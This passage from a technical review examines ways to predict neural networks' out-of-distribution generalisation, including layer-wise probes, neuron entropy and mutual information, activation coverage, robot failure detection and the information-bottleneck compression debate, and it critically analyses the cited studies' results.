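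A positive gap means that the probe recovers label information that the output layer does not express. The head may be using the wrong feature, but an overconfident head can also have a high cross-entropy even when most of its predictions are correct. Comparing the probe's accuracy with the head's helps to distinguish these cases.

The gap is harder to interpret before the last layer. The output layer is trained to read the last layer's activations, and early layers may encode the same information differently. In the language model that Dai and colleagues examined, the used score began below zero in the early layers and rose with depth, while the decodable score was positive from the start. They therefore rely on changes in the gap during training instead of its size. At the last layer they expect a negative gap, because their probe is more restricted than the model's output layer. The comparison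 also requires every layer to have the same number of activations, which is true of language models but not of many image networks.

One score can change while the other barely does. In a study of whether a model reveals which examples were in its training data, Dai and colleagues compared models before and after further training. Used information fell by as much as 0.83 nats in the later layers of models trained with reinforcement learning. A developer who tracked only a probe would have missed this fall, because decodable information changed by at most 0.10 nats.

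The gap is hard to use for predicting performance under shift because it may be close to zero on ID data. Training fits the head to the same loss on the same distribution, so a well-trained head is already close to the best linear probe on its layer. In the earlier example with a core and a spurious feature, the decodable and used scores are both 0.83 bits on the training data if the head outputs the correct probabilities. After the spurious feature reverses, the decodable score is unchanged but the used score falls to −1.11 bits. The resulting gap of 1.94 bits is the head's mismatch in Federici and colleagues' formula, and measuring it requires labels from after the shift.

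### Useful information in earlier layers

Retraining the head assumes that the last layer before it still holds the useful information. Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization*, tested this assumption by training a separate linear classifier on each layer of a frozen network. They trained the classifiers on labelled OOD data in one version and only on the network's original training data in the other. They then compared the best earlier layer with the last layer.

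With plenty of OOD labels, the best earlier layer of a ResNet beat the last layer by 16.8 percentage points on coloured digits, 6.3 on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, 1.6 on corrupted CIFAR-100 images and 6.3 on a version of CelebA with several spurious features. For vision transformers, the differences on the first three datasets were only 1.1, 1.3 and −0.2 points. These figures somewhat overstate the advantage of the earlier layers, because Uselis and Oh chose the best layer using the test data.

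The results were more striking when the classifiers learned only from ID data.

| Dataset | Original model | New classifier on the last layer | New classifier on the best earlier layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, worst group | 74.9% | 79.4% | 87.1% |
| CelebA, worst group | 46.9% | 56.0% | 82.0% |

On CelebA, using an earlier layer came within about six points of Kirichenko and colleagues' result with balanced data. The gains were smaller for other shifts, at 2 to 5 points on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and less than 1 point on two collections of unusual images of ImageNet classes.

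Uselis and Oh call this setting "zero-shot", although they used labelled OOD validation data to choose the layer, the learning rate and the strength of a penalty on the classifier's weights. This use of OOD labels may also explain why their new classifier on the last layer improved on the original model, whereas Hill and colleagues found no benefit from retraining on data with the original balance.

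An earlier layer can do better than the last one either because the last layer has lost useful information or because weights fitted to ID data transfer less well from it. On Waterbirds, classifiers trained with OOD labels reached 94.0% on layer 7 and 93.9% on layer 8, the last before the head, so layer 8 had evidently not lost the useful information. Classifiers trained on ID data reached 86.7% on layer 7 but 79.4% on layer 8, so their weights transferred less well from layer 8.

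On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the last layer of a ResNet seems to have lost information. Even with OOD labels, a linear classifier reached 75.7% on layer 6 and only 70.3% on layer 8. Adding a hidden layer to the classifier hardly helped, giving 75.7% and 71.0%. Layer 6 has more activations, but that does not explain its advantage, because it was still almost five points ahead when Uselis and Oh compressed every layer to 512 numbers per image.

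The earlier layers' advantage also depends on how much labelled OOD data the developer has. With no more than 3% of the OOD labels, the advantage was 5.7 points on Waterbirds and 27 points on the version of CelebA with several spurious features. With all the labels, it shrank to 0.1 and 3.2 points. The last layer held much of the information in a form that took more examples to learn. Voita and Titov's description length would reflect this need for more examples, but label information does not.

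Uselis and Oh suggest that the last layer is too specialised to the training examples, perhaps because the network has memorised the examples from rare groups. As evidence, they compared the distance between training and test images from the same group with the distance among the training images. For rare groups, the two distances differed most in the last layer. This suggests a weakness in their ID-only experiment, because the classifiers were trained on the same images as the network. Training the classifiers on held-out ID images might narrow the difference between layers.

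### Choosing the layer to measure

Using label information as an indicator requires choosing a layer to measure, and the obvious rules for choosing one from ID data give opposite answers. By the data-processing inequality, I(Z;Y) can't increase from one layer to the next, so choosing the layer with the most label information favours the earliest. In Uselis and Oh's experiments, linear-probe accuracy on ID data generally increased with depth, so choosing the layer with the most usable information favours the last. The best layer for OOD data in the same experiments was often an intermediate one.

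The position of the best layer also varied. Layer 7 did well on Waterbirds and layer 5 on CelebA. Even with the same type of network and the same image corruption, the best layer for CIFAR-10 was often not the best for CIFAR-100. A developer could use OOD labels to find the best layer, but the result would no longer be an intrinsic indicator.

A fixed convention avoids this problem. Uselis and Oh found that the layer just before the last one consistently outperformed the last in their ResNets, with or without OOD labels for training. The convention is less reliable for other designs. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, the last layer of a vision transformer was slightly ahead, at 47.7% against 47.5%. It is safer to report the measurement for every layer and choose the main one before looking at any OOD results. An experimenter who tries eight layers and reports only the one that best matches OOD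 accuracy will overstate how well the indicator works.

### When the label moves to another direction

Suppose a layer has two activations whose joint distribution is the same in every direction, like a round cloud of points, and a straight line through the centre perfectly separates cows from other animals. A shift then turns the dividing line by an angle θ but leaves the cloud unchanged. The activations carry 1 bit of information about the label both before and after the shift. A probe that keeps the old line is wrong on a fraction θ/180° of the examples, so its accuracy is 83% after a turn of 30°, 50% after 90°, and 0% after 180°, which is the case where a spurious feature reverses.

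Three probes can distinguish information that has moved from information that has disappeared.

| Train and test on ID data | Train on ID data, test on OOD data | Train and test on OOD data | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | good | good | the relation between activations and label is stable |
| good | poor | good | the information is present but has moved |
| good | poor | poor | the information is lost, or the probe can't extract it |

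In *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough*, Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2026) applied this design to Pi0, a model that controls a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. They taught it ten tasks one after another, mixing in stored examples of earlier tasks to prevent forgetting, and repeated this for four sets of tasks. They then tested it on the earlier tasks under seven changes, including new camera angles, lighting and wording.

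The model forgot almost nothing on the original versions of the tasks. The average drop in success rate after it learned later tasks was at most 0.03, and three of the four sets improved slightly. On the altered versions, the average drops were 0.40, 0.48, 0.42 and 0.16, and success often fell to about zero after one or two more tasks. An indicator that tracked performance on the original tasks would not have detected these drops.

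The probes predicted the positions of the gripper and the object it was handling. Ruiz and colleagues scored them with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average position. The probe trained on ID data and tested on OOD data had the lowest score of the three in 96.6% of comparisons for the gripper and 92.9% for the object. For the object, its median R² was −1.32 on the activations that combine vision and language and −3.33 on those that produce the movements, so its squared error was 2.3 and 4.3 times that of guessing the average. Probes trained on OOD data scored higher in most cases, but not as high as probes trained and tested on ID data.

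This matches the second row of the table, but the very low scores may partly reflect how the probes were fitted. Ruiz and colleagues used ordinary least squares with no penalty on large weights. Such a probe can give a large weight to an activation that barely varies on ID data, and then make enormous errors when that activation varies more. This can happen even if the relation between activations and position stays the same. The study also covers only one model and one random seed, and its probes predict positions rather than class labels. It does not establish that the change in the activations caused the robot's failures.

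In the two simpler sets of tasks, the same tasks failed at the same stages of training under all seven changes, with average correlations of 0.73 and 0.82 between changes. Testing a model under one kind of change may therefore reveal something about its weaknesses under others, although this requires shifted data and so is not an intrinsic indicator.

### Probes that predict whether a language model is right

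Language models provide a larger body of evidence on probes that fail to transfer. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained more than 2,000 probes to predict from a model's activations whether its answer was correct. They kept the test datasets the same and trained each kind of probe on data that differed from them by increasing amounts.

They compute the score by rejecting the answers that the probe marks as most doubtful and tracking the quality of the rest. The score is 1 for a perfect ranking of the answers, 0 for a random one and negative for one worse than random. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B on questions with short answers. The last column uses the probability that the model assigned to its own answer instead of a probe.

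| Data used to train the probe | Middle layer | Final layer | Model's own probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test (ID) | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Several other datasets, including the same task | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | −0.12 | 0.57 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | −0.14 | 0.57 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.57 |

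The middle-layer probe is the best of these on ID data but worse than the model's own probability in every other row. For long answers, its score fell from 0.32 on ID data to between 0.03 and 0.12 elsewhere, but there the model's own probability was no better than chance. Quadrupling the training data made little difference to the middle-layer probe on a different task.

Stacey and colleagues conclude that the activations still carry information about correctness under the shift, because linear probes trained and tested within each dataset still work, but that the relation between the activations and correctness changes. They found the two directions in the activations that best predicted correctness in the training data. On TriviaQA questions, predictions from these directions had a rank correlation with correctness of 0.54 when the training data also came from TriviaQA, and 0.27 when it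 came from a different task. On PubMedQA, which has longer answers, the same change lowered the correlation from 0.35 to −0.09.

Design choices that barely mattered on ID data had large effects on OOD data. A probe that used activations averaged over the whole answer scored 0.58 on ID data, and one that used only the last token scored 0.57. When trained on a different task, they scored 0.25 and 0.09. Middle layers were again more robust than final ones, as in the image experiments of Uselis and Oh. However, one of the six language models that Stacey and colleagues checked did better with later layers.

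Some of the apparent failure comes from how the study scored correctness. Its main score is automatic and agreed only weakly with human preferences on long summaries. When another language model judged the answers for both training and testing, the probes' score for long answers fell only from 0.69 to 0.46 on a different task. Noise in the labels can look like information that has moved, so researchers studying probe transfer should check the labels before attributing a failure to the activations. The study's shifts also change several things at once, including the subject, the difficulty and the length of the answers.

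### Which checks need OOD labels

Most of these tests are ways to diagnose a failure after the developer has labels from the new setting.

| Check | Labels needed | Possible as an intrinsic indicator? |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between decodable and used information on ID data | ID | yes |
| Probe accuracy at each layer on ID data | ID | yes |
| New head fitted to balanced data | ID or OOD, with the spurious feature recorded | only if ID data contain every combination |
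| Choice of the best layer for OOD data | OOD | no |
| Probe trained on ID data and tested on OOD data | OOD | no |
| Probe trained and tested on OOD data | OOD | no |
| Gap between decodable and used information on OOD data | OOD | no |

Balanced data are a borderline case. A developer who has recorded the background of every bird can build a balanced set from ID images, as long as some water birds appear on land and some land birds on water. But the same records let the developer measure worst-group accuracy directly, using the head that the model will use in practice. The new head is then more useful for repairing the model than for predicting its performance.

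The two checks that need only ordinary ID labels can show that a head leaves label information unused on familiar data, or that an earlier layer holds information the last one lacks. Either finding gives a developer a reason to try a different head or layer. Choosing between them still depends on which features will stay reliable, and the checks can't detect information that will move, because the move happens after the measurement.

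## Information among neurons, measured without labels

The measurements so far relate activations to labels. Using only unlabelled ID examples, a developer can also measure how varied a network's units are and how closely their activations change together. Bansal and colleagues argue that these patterns show how a network has solved its task.

Researchers usually expose a shortcut by collecting labelled examples on which it fails, such as cows on beaches. This takes a lot of work and covers only the shortcuts they already suspect. Bansal and colleagues instead look in the activations for signs of two kinds of failure. Heuristic memorisation is when a network learns a shortcut, such as using grass to identify cows, and example-level memorisation is when it learns the labels of individual training examples, including wrong ones.

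### Entropy and redundancy

The algorithm runs a set of examples through the network and records the activation of every neuron. It then bins each neuron's activations, usually into 100 equal intervals, and computes their entropy. It uses the nearest-neighbour method of Kraskov and colleagues to estimate the mutual information between every pair of neurons. To rank networks, Bansal and colleagues average the entropies over neurons and the mutual information over pairs.

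Measuring mutual information between pairs of neurons avoids the high dimensionality that makes I(Z;Y) hard to estimate, because each estimate involves only two numbers per example. However, a layer of 512 neurons has 130,816 pairs. Pairwise estimates can also miss redundancy among larger groups. For example, if one neuron shows whether the signs of two independent neurons agree, any two of the three determine the third, yet the mutual information of every pair is zero.

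The entropy estimate is sensitive to outliers. If a neuron's activations on 10,000 examples are spread evenly between 0 and 1, their entropy over 100 equal intervals is log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits. Adding one example with an activation of 10 makes each interval ten times as wide, so the other examples occupy only ten intervals and the entropy falls to about 3.3 bits.

Bansal and colleagues test two hypotheses.

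| What the network has memorised | Entropy of single neurons | Mutual information between neurons |
|---|---|---|
| A shortcut | low | high |
| Individual examples | high | low |

A shortcut like grass has few values, so neurons that all respond to it vary little and vary together. A network that memorises thousands of arbitrary labels has to tell individual examples apart, so its neurons need to respond in many different ways. Bansal and colleagues suggest this difference in complexity as one possible cause of the pattern.

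The reasoning assumes that the shortcut is simpler than the core feature. In a dataset where half the photographs show cows on grass and the rest show neither, every neuron in one network might switch on for grass, and every neuron in another for a crude cow shape. In both networks, each neuron then has an entropy of 1 bit, and each pair of neurons shares 1 bit of information. Neither measure distinguishes the network that will fail on photographs of cows on a beach from the one that will work.

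### Digits, film reviews and shuffled labels

For Colored MNIST, Bansal and colleagues sorted handwritten digits into two classes, 0–4 and 5–9, and coloured the images green or red. They trained small networks on five versions of the data, with α = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, where α is the fraction of images that had the colour assigned to their class. The other images presumably had random colours, because giving them all the opposite colour would make colour a perfect predictor at α = 0 as well as at α = 1.

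As α rose, accuracy on validation data without the correlation fell, and so did the entropy of the neurons, most sharply at α = 1. Mutual information between neurons rose.

Sentiment Adjectives uses about 6,000 film reviews that contain either positive adjectives such as "great" or negative ones such as "awful", but not both. The adjectives already matched the label in 67% of reviews, and Bansal and colleagues changed labels among the other 33% to strengthen the shortcut. They then fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model. Entropy again fell and mutual information rose as the shortcut became more reliable. Entropy changed mainly in the later layers, so a measurement on an early layer could have missed the effect.

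To produce example-level memorisation, they shuffled the labels of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the training examples in both the ordinary digits and the film reviews. Entropy rose and mutual information fell as they shuffled more labels, in line with the second hypothesis. On the digits, shuffling just a quarter of the labels clearly raised entropy. DistilBERT's entropy hardly changed until they had shuffled a large share, perhaps because its pretraining made it less prone to memorise.

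The shuffled-label experiments test the networks on ordinary digits and reviews with correct labels, so the inputs do not shift. A developer with a small set of reliably labelled ID examples could therefore detect the problem by measuring accuracy. Only the shortcut experiments are direct evidence about OOD generalisation.

### Biographies and animals

Bansal and colleagues also studied shortcuts they had not created themselves. In the Bias-in-Bios dataset, a model predicts a person's occupation from a short biography, and gender can serve as a shortcut because, for example, most professors in the data are men. They used RoBERTa language models from *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov, 2022), which had been trained on different versions of the data. Some versions left out names and gendered words ("scrubbing").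 Others balanced the number of women and men in each occupation, either by dropping examples (subsampling) or repeating them (oversampling).

The network trained on the original biographies had the lowest entropy, as the first hypothesis predicts, but the other networks showed no consistent order. Mutual information separated the networks trained on scrubbed text from those trained on the full text, and it tended to be higher when a description-length probe could extract gender more easily.

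Orgad and colleagues use "compression" to mean how easily information can be extracted from a representation. This is a property of the representation and need not match the model's behaviour. They also measured how strongly the gap in correct predictions between women and men correlated with the share of women in each occupation.

| Training data | Compression of gender | Correlation of the gap with the share of women | Same correlation after retraining the head |
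|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Oversampled | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Subsampled | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Scrubbed | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Subsampling made the predictions much less biased but hardly changed how easily a probe could detect gender. When Orgad and colleagues retrained only the head, most of the bias returned. Much of the improvement was therefore in the head, which is not included when redundancy is measured among neurons in the layer below.

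The table also complicates the entropy result. Measured by compression, gender is most accessible in the oversampled network, so that network should have had the lowest entropy, but the original network had the lowest.

Another problem with calling these measurements intrinsic is that, for Bias-in-Bios, Bansal and colleagues computed the activations on biographies with equal numbers of women and men in each occupation. The calculation uses no labels, but assembling such a set requires knowing each person's gender and occupation, and the set's distribution differs from that of the original training data.

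The last experiment used photographs of six kinds of animal from the NICO++ dataset. Each animal appeared in one of six shared contexts in the unbalanced training set, such as bears on grass and dogs in water, and in all six in the balanced set. Image networks trained on the balanced set had higher entropy in all four blocks of layers, and their mutual information also differed in the predicted direction. This supports the hypothesis, but two training conditions are too few to show how well the measures rank a larger set of models.

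### What the rank correlations can support

Bansal and colleagues then ranked the networks by each measure and compared each ranking with one based on labelled tests. They used Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs of networks that are in the same order in both rankings minus the share that are in opposite orders. The table includes one of their baselines, the 2-norm, which measures the overall size of a network's weights.

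| Setting and labelled test | Networks | Mean entropy | Mean mutual information | 2-norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, accuracy | 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.20 |
| Sentiment Adjectives, accuracy | 5 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| Shuffled digits, accuracy | 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Shuffled reviews, accuracy | 5 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Bias-in-Bios, compression of gender | 6 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
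| Bias-in-Bios, gap in correct predictions | 6 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.60 |
| Bias-in-Bios, gap in the reliability of predictions | 6 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.87 |

The number of networks follows from the experimental design, and the correlations are consistent with it. The synthetic settings have five levels of α or of shuffling, so each has five networks, which form ten pairs. Without ties, τ must then be a multiple of 0.2, and all the synthetic values are. Bias-in-Bios has three ways of sampling the data, each with full and scrubbed text, which makes six networks and 15 pairs. The values 0.07, 0.33 and 0.47 are 1/15, 5/15 and 7/15, which five networks could not produce without ties. The paper's record of computing time lists five training configurations for this experiment, but that appears to be an error.

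With so few networks, high correlations arise fairly easily by chance. Five networks can be ordered in 120 ways, of which 5 (about 4%) give a τ of at least 0.8 and 14 (12%) give at least 0.6. The perfect scores are stronger evidence, since each has a 1 in 120 chance of arising at random, but entropy and mutual information were measured on the same networks, so their scores don't confirm each other independently. With six networks, half of all orderings give a τ of at least 0.07, and 7% give at least 0.60.

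On Bias-in-Bios, information among neurons agrees best with compression, which is another measurement of the representation. It agrees only weakly with the two measures of biased behaviour, and the 2-norm does considerably better on both. Bansal and colleagues point out that the norms they tested are inconsistent across settings. The 2-norm failed on both synthetic shortcuts, and another norm ranked the shuffled digits perfectly but the shuffled reviews in exactly the wrong order. That is a fair reason not to rely on norms, but the Bias-in-Bios results do not show that information among neurons is a better guide to behaviour.

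For shuffled digits, the neuron measures and the norms may reflect much the same thing. Across those networks, mean entropy and mean mutual information had absolute correlations of 0.94 to 1 with three norms. On Colored MNIST, the absolute correlations were 0.14 to 0.58, so there the neuron measures captured something the norms did not.

All these comparisons are between networks trained on different data. A developer usually chooses among models trained on the same data, which are likely to differ less in how they use a shortcut. The experiments with coloured digits show that the measures respond to a large change in the training correlation, but not that they can be used to identify the better of two networks trained with the same correlation. The experiments also do not compare the measures with ID accuracy as predictors of OOD accuracy.

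### Departures in both directions

Under the two hypotheses, low entropy can indicate a shortcut and high entropy can indicate memorised examples. A developer who always preferred the network with the highest entropy would rank the Colored MNIST networks perfectly and the shuffled-digit networks in exactly the wrong order. The positive correlations in the table therefore depend on knowing which failure to expect and using it to decide whether higher or lower entropy counts as better.

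Bansal and colleagues acknowledge this limit. A user must either know what kind of memorisation to expect or already have a model that generalises well to use as a reference. But someone who knows that a model generalises well has probably already done the testing that an intrinsic indicator was supposed to replace.

A network may also fail in both ways at once. If grass identifies cows in 95% of the training photographs, a network can rely on grass for most of them and memorise the exceptions. The shortcut would lower its entropy and the memorisation would raise it, so the average could look normal.

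Even with a reference model, the comparison is valid only between similar networks. Bansal and colleagues trained networks with one to four layers on Colored MNIST and the shuffled digits. At each depth, entropy changed in the predicted direction, but its range differed between depths. They conclude that entropy values are probably not comparable across networks of different capacity, and warn that the same may apply to different architectures and training settings. The comparison therefore can't be used for many ordinary decisions, such as whether to use a small network or a large one.

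Entropy varies widely across the neurons of a single network, as does mutual information across pairs of neurons. This spread is a further obstacle. Bansal and colleagues caution that practitioners could find it hard to tell two models apart even when their values of α differ by 0.5.

### Coverage of a neuron's range

Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron Activation Coverage*, expect a network to be more robust if its training data cover more of each neuron's activation range. They borrow the idea from software testing, where code that no test has run is more likely to contain undetected bugs.

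They first convert a neuron's activation z into a state between 0 and 1:

state = σ(z × ∂D/∂z),

where σ is an S-shaped function and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between equal probabilities for all classes and the model's own output. The derivative measures how much the neuron influences that output, so the state depends on the head as well as on the activation. It doesn't require the correct label.

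The coverage at a given state is min(κ, r)/r, where κ is the density of training examples there and r is the density that counts as full coverage. The score averages this over all states and neurons. With r = 1, a neuron whose states are spread evenly from 0 to 1 scores 1, and one whose states are spread evenly over a tenth of that range scores 0.1.

Liu and colleagues tested the score on DomainBed, a benchmark in which models train on some domains and are tested on another. They report a positive correlation between the score and OOD accuracy across architectures and datasets. For one vision transformer, the score's rank correlation with OOD accuracy was 11.6% better than that of ID validation accuracy. Bansal and colleagues did not make this comparison, so the result is better evidence that unlabelled activations can help to choose a model.

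However, coverage measures spread and involves no mutual information, so the result is not evidence that redundancy between neurons indicates out-of-distribution generalisation. Coverage also treats more spread as better in every case. If memorising individual examples spreads out these states as it does raw activations, a network that has memorised wrong labels could receive a high score.

### Removing low-entropy bits

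In *Low-Entropy Latent Variables Hurt Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Schoots and Cope (2023) use entropy to compare units within one network. They hypothesise that a network learns to recognise a common feature in many situations, but may recognise a rare one only in the training image where that feature appeared. If so, a unit that almost always has the same value on training data should be less reliable on new data.

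They trained pairs of networks on CIFAR-10 photographs without class labels. The first network encodes a photograph as a message of 64 to 512 bits. The second uses the message to pick out the photograph from a set of 3, 5, 10 or 20. Each unit is a bit, so its entropy can be calculated from how often it is 1. A bit that is 1 in 5% of photographs has an entropy of 0.29 bits.

After training 51 usable pairs, Schoots and Cope replaced up to a quarter of the bits with the uninformative value 0.5. The table gives the mean change in accuracy, in percentage points, on CIFAR-10 and on three datasets where the shift had lowered accuracy.

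| Bits removed | CIFAR-10 (ID) | Tissue images | Handwritten digits | Plant leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest entropy | +1.6 | −2.0 | +9.4 | +3.0 |
| Highest entropy | −4.3 | −7.8 | −16.6 | −18.5 |
| Random | +2.5 | +3.4 | +4.2 | +2.1 |

Removing low-entropy bits helped most on handwritten digits. But removing random bits also helped on all three OOD datasets, with an average gain of 3.2 points compared with 3.5 for low-entropy bits. On tissue images, removing random bits was better by 5.4 points. Schoots and Cope found every change statistically significant, but the results varied greatly between models, with a standard deviation of 23.7 points for low-entropy bits on plant leaves.

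The gains occurred mainly in models trained on the easier tasks. Removing about a quarter of the bits, those with the lowest entropy, raised scores on handwritten digits by 16.6 points for models trained to choose among 3 photographs and by 22.2 for those trained with 5. Scores fell by 3.3 points with 10 photographs and rose by 0.7 with 20. Schoots and Cope could not tell whether task difficulty caused the difference or the models trained on harder tasks were simply worse. They also had no clear explanation for the improvement on CIFAR-10 itself.

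The clearest result, that removing high-entropy bits does damage, is expected on any data because those bits can carry the most information. It doesn't show that they are reliable under distribution shift. If half the training photographs show grass, a bit that records whether grass is present has the highest possible entropy, so this method would keep it. The method targets rare features that a network has learned poorly, whereas Bansal and colleagues are concerned with common features that it has learned too well.

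### Predicting when a robot will fail

Information measured without class labels can also give warnings while a system is running. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tri-Info*, apply it to six robot-control models, among them Pi0, the one that Ruiz and colleagues probed. They compute three quantities over a moving window, usually the last 30 steps of an attempt at a task:

- the entropy of the robot's actions;
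- the mutual information between consecutive actions;
- the mutual information between an action and the observations before and after it.

Different failures change these signals differently. The entropy of the robot's actions falls sharply when it freezes and rises above that of successful attempts when it drifts away from its goal. When the robot behaves as if it held an object that it never grasped, its actions are no longer related to what it observes. Entropy can again rise or fall, but here a detector trained on past failures learns which patterns indicate failure.

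The estimates are rough because each window supplies only 29 consecutive, related samples, and an autoencoder first compresses the model's internal activations to seven numbers for actions and seven for observations. Yang and colleagues treat the absolute values as meaningless and use only how the signals change over time. A small recurrent network converts each signal into a probability of failure, and the detector averages the three probabilities.

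They tested how much access to the model's internals helps the detector. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures the detector flags and the share of successes it doesn't flag, so random guessing gives 0.5. The first transfer is from one robot model to another in simulation, and the second is from simulation to a different model on a real robot.

| Inputs to the detector | Same setting | New model | Real robot | Mean of the two transfers |
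|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal activations for actions and observations | 0.881 | 0.906 | 0.824 | 0.865 |
| Internal activations for actions, measured joint positions | 0.876 | 0.913 | 0.547 | 0.730 |
| Executed actions, internal activations for observations | 0.897 | 0.771 | 0.752 | 0.761 |
| Executed actions, measured joint positions | 0.880 | 0.859 | 0.729 | 0.794 |

Internal activations make almost no difference in the original setting but raise the mean under shift from 0.794 to 0.865. The gain requires using them for both actions and observations, since using them for just one does worse than not using them. The full detector scored only 0.70 on a third transfer, to a real robot that had to put a block in a cup, which lowers its mean over all three transfers to 0.81.

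Simpler statistics of the actions did as well as the information measures in the original settings. The average distance between similar actions, computed on the same compressed activations, scored 0.87 over three settings, compared with 0.83 for Tri-Info, but its score fell to 0.69 on the three transfers. The average change from one action to the next was the best simple statistic under shift, at 0.71. The information measures therefore had an advantage only under shift, and a simple statistic still beat them on one of the three transfers.

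Yang and colleagues train the detector on attempts from the original setting, labelled as successes or failures, and set its alarm threshold using the successful ones. They also need unlabelled attempts from each new setting, to fit a new autoencoder. In their experiments, these unlabelled attempts included the test attempts. The detector is not an intrinsic indicator in the sense used here, because it depends on labelled failures and on data from the setting where the robot will work.

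Predicting a failed attempt also differs from ranking models. The detector has to separate one robot's good attempts from its bad ones, whereas a developer choosing a model needs to know which robot will succeed more often. The developer could in principle rank models by how often the detector flags their attempts, but only if its error rates are similar for every model. Suppose one model fails in 10% of attempts and another in 20%, and the detector catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 20% of successes for both models. It then flags 26% of the first model's attempts and 32% of the second's, which ranks them correctly. If it instead wrongly flags 30% of the first model's successes, it flags 35% of that model's attempts, and the first model is wrongly ranked below the second.

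## Measures of how much a model keeps or learns overall

Some measures count information without regard to the task. Input information, I(X;Z), is the total information a representation retains about its input. Epiplexity is how much structure a learner with limited computing power can extract from a dataset. Neither requires data from the new setting, and researchers have linked both to generalisation, but they disagree about whether low input information is a good or bad sign.

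### The information bottleneck

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek proposed the information bottleneck in 1999 as a way to define a good representation. A representation is sufficient if it retains everything the input reveals about the label, so that I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y). It is also minimal if no other sufficient representation retains less about the input. For a photograph, it would record how likely the picture is to show a cow and nothing about the clouds. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, explain that exact solutions exist only for special distributions. The bottleneck therefore allows a compromise, the representation that minimises

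I(X;Z) − β I(Z;Y),

where β sets how many bits of input detail one bit of label information is worth.

Both terms depend only on the training distribution, so minimising them can discard the wrong feature. In the running example, adding the core feature C to a representation that already holds the spurious feature S raises label information by 0.12 bits and input information by 0.58 bits. Unless β is above about 5, S alone therefore gives a better value than C and S together, although its error after the shift is about twice as large.

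### Why input information is infinite or constant

In an ordinary network, the input X determines the activations Z, so H(Z | X) = 0 and I(X;Z) equals the entropy of Z. If the activations vary continuously, that entropy is infinite, because specifying a real number exactly takes infinitely many digits.

For a finite list of inputs, the mutual information between inputs and activations, I(X;Z), is finite but still uninformative. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) considers networks with strictly increasing activation functions, such as tanh. For almost any weights, such a network gives each input different activations. The activations therefore identify the input, and I(X;Z) equals the entropy of the inputs, H(X), before, during and after training. For 4,096 equally likely inputs, this is 12 bits in every layer.

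Noise makes I(X;Z) informative because inputs with nearly equal activations become indistinguishable. Goldfeld and colleagues illustrate this with one noisy tanh neuron and four inputs, three from one class and one from the other. The weight starts at zero, so all four inputs produce the same output and I(X;Z) is 0. Training first spreads the outputs apart, and I(X;Z) would be 2 bits if all four were fully distinguishable. The outputs for the three inputs from the same class then merge as they approach the limit of the tanh function. I(X;Z) would be 1.5 bits once two have merged and 0.81 bits once all three have. The label's entropy is also 0.81 bits, so by then the output carries information only about the label.

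### The dispute over compression

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained tanh networks on a task with 12 binary inputs, or 4,096 possible patterns. They divided each activation's range into 30 intervals to estimate how much information the activations carried about the input and the label during training. Label information rose quickly in a short fitting phase, then input information fell slowly in a much longer compression phase. They attributed the compression to the randomness of using only a sample of the data at each training step, and believed that compression largely explained why deep networks do not overfit.

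Saxe, Bansal and colleagues disputed this in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2018). *What Information Does a ResNet Compress?* (2020) lists three of their objections:

- Compression may come from combining intervals with tanh, whose outputs pile up at −1 and 1 as the weights grow. Networks with ReLU, an activation function that has no upper limit, did not compress.
- A deep linear network generalised without compressing.
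- In ReLU networks, the training steps went from mostly signal to mostly noise, as the theory predicts, but no compression followed.

According to *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026), Saxe and colleagues also saw similar compression when each training step used all the data, which removes the random sampling that was supposed to cause it.

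Goldfeld and colleagues then argued that neither side had measured I(X;Z). Its true value is constant in these tanh networks, so the changes in the plots had to be estimation errors. With narrower intervals, the curves flattened towards 12 bits. The estimates instead tracked clustering, the tendency of activations for inputs of the same class to move closer together.

Compression can still be real in a network with internal noise. Goldfeld and colleagues added a little noise to the 12-input tanh network and found that it compressed, with a test accuracy of 97%. When they trained the same network with a constraint on its weights that kept the activations from clustering, compression almost disappeared, but accuracy was 98%. Late in training, test loss began to rise in the unconstrained network while two of its layers were still compressing, but it did not rise in the constrained one.

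Later experiments found compression in some networks and not in others. Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, adapted their estimators to each network's activations and found compression even without activation functions that level off. The amount varied widely between random initialisations, and only compression in the last layer was positively correlated with generalisation. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, calculated exact mutual information for networks whose activations have limited precision. Among hidden layers, they saw compression only in the last one, and only with tanh.

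Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, provide the most direct test of whether compression accompanies accuracy. They trained 375 networks with hidden activations of 0 or 1, which makes I(X;Z) finite. But with 10,000 images, the estimate is reliable only in layers of about ten neurons. In wider layers, almost every image has its own activation pattern, so the estimate approaches log₂ 10,000 = 13.3 bits whatever the true value.

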